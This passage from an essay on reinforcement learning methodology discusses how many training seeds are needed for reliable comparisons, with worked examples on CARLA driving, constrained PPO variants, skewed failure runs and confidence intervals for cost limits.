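Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reached a much larger number. They ran eight algorithms on 14 classic test environments, with about 334,000 runs for each combination, to closely approximate the true results. They then drew 1,000 experiments of each size, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, from these runs and checked how often the bootstrap intervals missed the true result.

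They concluded that researchers should not rely on these intervals for general benchmarks with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. Even at 100 seeds, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale that generally runs from 0 to 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds.

| Source | Question | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tomilin and colleagues | How precisely do we know each method's score on a task? | 5 to 10 |
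| Colas and colleagues | Is one method better than another on one task? | 10 to 20 for large differences |
| Jordan and colleagues | Which of eight methods is best across 14 environments? | 100 to over 1,000 |

Two methods can each have a reasonably precise score and still be hard to tell apart, because the difference between the scores is less certain than either score alone. If the methods have similar averages and each has a half-width of 22%, the half-width for their difference is about 31% of the average. A five-seed comparison would then usually miss a 20% improvement.

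The experiment by Jordan and colleagues is harder, partly because their best three algorithms had similar scores, and small differences take many more seeds to detect. They also corrected for 112 combinations of algorithm and environment, so their intervals depended on the extreme tails of the bootstrap results, which small samples represent poorly. They needed far fewer seeds when they compared three algorithms with well-separated scores.

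Comparing a new method with PPO-Lagrangian on one set of CARLA routes is the same kind of problem that Colas and colleagues studied. They estimated that 10 to 15 seeds would give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.93 standard deviations between two popular algorithms on Half-Cheetah. That may be slightly optimistic, since a difference of one standard deviation required close to 20 seeds in their own simulations. A study that ranks eight constrained methods over many towns and traffic densities would need seed counts closer to those of Jordan and colleagues.

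### Selecting seeds, checkpoints and settings

All of these tests assume that the experimenter reports every run. Colas and colleagues mention papers that average only the best-performing runs. PPO's collision rate averages 0.262 with a standard deviation of 0.115, so the best of five seeds would have an expected rate of about 0.13. If only that seed were reported, plain PPO would look slightly safer than PPO-LTL-A, whose average is 0.143.

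Picking the best checkpoint takes advantage of swings within a run in the same way. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) measured these swings over the last 20 checkpoints. The typical standard deviation within a run was between 5 and 21 points of return for two methods based on deep Q-networks, compared with at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. Choosing the highest checkpoint would therefore raise the scores of the two Q-network methods much more than the score of the paper's method.

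Reusing the tuning seeds in the final result causes the same bias as choosing settings on the test routes. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning on several seeds and testing on others. It also warns that it is unfair to report tuning seeds for the new method but fresh seeds for the baselines. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) likewise describe searching for settings first, then doing a new set of runs for the comparison.

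Using few seeds can also lead a team to choose the wrong setting. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ran every setting 250 times to find the best one, then simulated teams that chose from only three runs. With ten seeds or fewer, tuning separately for each environment lost several times as much performance as choosing one setting for all of them. A CARLA team could choose one setting for all its tuning routes instead of one for each town.

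PPO-LTL-A has the lowest collision rate of the 22 PPO-LTL settings tested in CARLA. Collision rates from different seeds of the same setting have a pooled standard deviation of about 0.124, so an average of three seeds has a standard error of 0.072. If all 22 settings were equally safe, their averages should have a standard deviation of about that size, and the actual standard deviation is 0.067.

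Seed noise alone can therefore explain all the variation in collision rate among the 22 settings. If every setting had a true rate of 0.24, we would expect the lowest of the 22 averages to be about 0.10, which is below PPO-LTL-A's 0.143. The table gives no reason to prefer one setting over another on safety, though their true rates may still differ. Training PPO-LTL-A again with new seeds would show how much of its advantage was luck.

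### Failed runs and skewed results

Reinforcement learning results are often far from normally distributed because some runs fail completely. In CRAX, the confidence intervals for the hardest tasks still had half-widths of about 30% with 20 seeds, because the robot occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

Suppose a constrained method produces a policy with a cost of 0.05 in 90% of training runs and 0.75 in the other 10%. Its true average cost is 0.12, which exceeds a limit of 0.10. But 73% of experiments with three seeds would include none of the high-cost runs. The measured cost in those experiments would be 0.05 with almost no spread, and any test would show the method meeting the limit.

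Only running more seeds protects against missing such failures, but the choice of average matters too. The median is the middle result, and the interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results. With enough seeds, both would be about 0.05 in this example. They vary less than the mean, so they need fewer seeds to tell two methods apart. Jordan and colleagues used the mean because it includes the worst runs, which matter when a method must work reliably. For the same reason, a safety comparison should use the mean cost and list the failed runs. An engineer who can test several policies and discard the bad ones may reasonably care more about the median.

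Rank-based tests do not solve the problem. The Mann–Whitney test ranks the results from all seeds together and assumes that both methods' results have distributions with the same shape and spread. In the 2019 simulations, it produced many false positives when only one method had skewed results, and adding seeds made this worse. Welch's test did better, but its false positive rate was still about 10% when a normal distribution was compared with a skewed, wider one. Colas and colleagues had already recommended using Welch's test with a significance threshold stricter than 0.05.

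Dropping failed runs as outliers is hard to justify. Patterson and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes exclude rats that perform poorly, because known genes can explain the failure. There is rarely a comparable reason in reinforcement learning. A run that stopped because the simulator crashed can be repeated, but a policy that learned to drive into walls is a result of the method.

### Testing whether a method meets its limit

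A measured cost below the limit may also be luck. To show that a method meets its limit on average, the experimenter needs the upper end of a confidence interval to be below the limit:

$$\bar{x} + t^*\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \le d$$

Only the upper end of the confidence interval matters here, so the multiplier for 95% confidence is smaller: 2.92 for three seeds, 2.13 for five and 1.83 for ten. PPO-LTL-B has an average cost of 0.08 and a limit of 0.1. With three seeds, the upper end stays below the limit only if the standard deviation between seeds is below about 0.012. The paper doesn't report the spread in cost, so readers can't check this.

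It is better to say that a method meets the cost limit only if the whole interval for its cost is below the limit, and that it exceeds the limit only if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the result is unresolved. Failing to find a cost significantly above the limit is not enough to call a method feasible, because a noisy experiment with few seeds would nearly always pass that test.

With only a few seeds, it will often be unclear whether policies trained to sit just under a cost limit actually meet it. If the true cost is 0.08, the limit is 0.10 and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.05, about 40 seeds are needed for an 80% chance of confirming that the method meets the limit. If the true cost is 0.05, eight seeds are enough. A team that has to show that its method meets a limit of 0.10 can therefore save a lot of computing by training with a stricter limit, at some loss of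 reward.

The share of seeds that meet the limit needs its own confidence interval, because each seed either passes or fails. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If eight out of ten seeds meet the limit, it runs from 49% to 94%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* used this interval with 50 seeds, and even 50 successes out of 50 gave a lower bound of 92.9%.

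Comparing the share of passing seeds between methods takes many seeds, because a pass or fail gives less information than the cost itself. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of two neural networks in a grid world, found that detecting a difference of ten percentage points in the share of successful seeds would take 93 seeds, and a difference of five points would take 369. In CARLA, it makes more sense to compare methods on their average cost and report the share of passing seeds as a description.

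### What a study with few seeds may claim

The usual defence of small studies is that more seeds would take too much computing. At 22 hours per run, 15 seeds for each of two methods take about four weeks on one GPU. With CaRL's full training budget, the same 30 runs would take 30 weeks on eight GPUs. If reviewers demanded this many seeds from everyone, only a few wealthy laboratories could publish CARLA results.

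Limited computing is a weaker reason for using few seeds when training runs are short. Each run in the PPO-LTL study took 43 minutes, so training PPO and PPO-LTL-A with 15 seeds each would take about 21 hours. The paper's 20 other settings used 60 runs, about twice as much computing. Running fewer variants with more seeds would have tested the main claim better.

A few seeds can also be enough when the effect is large. Welch's test has 80% power to detect a difference of about 3.1 standard deviations with three seeds per method, 2.0 with five and 1.3 with ten. CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach would be large enough, since Roach's driving score had a standard deviation of no more than 10 points between seeds. PPO-LTL-A's lead over PPO is only about one standard deviation.

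If even one of three seeds produces a policy that drives a difficult route without a collision, the study has shown that the method can produce such a policy, though not how often it will. Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations of this kind from scientific studies, which test a specific claim under controlled conditions. Jordan and colleagues advise researchers to soften claims about rankings and present benchmark results as examples of possible outcomes. They also recommend smaller experiments on how an algorithm works. For a constrained method, one such experiment could check whether the multiplier rises when the cost exceeds the limit, which is visible within a single run.

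A defensible claim would be that PPO-LTL-A's average collision rate over three seeds was 0.119 lower than PPO's, with a 95% interval from 0.37 lower to 0.14 higher. Publishing each seed's result would make even an inconclusive study useful, because another team could add seeds trained with the same code and settings instead of starting again.
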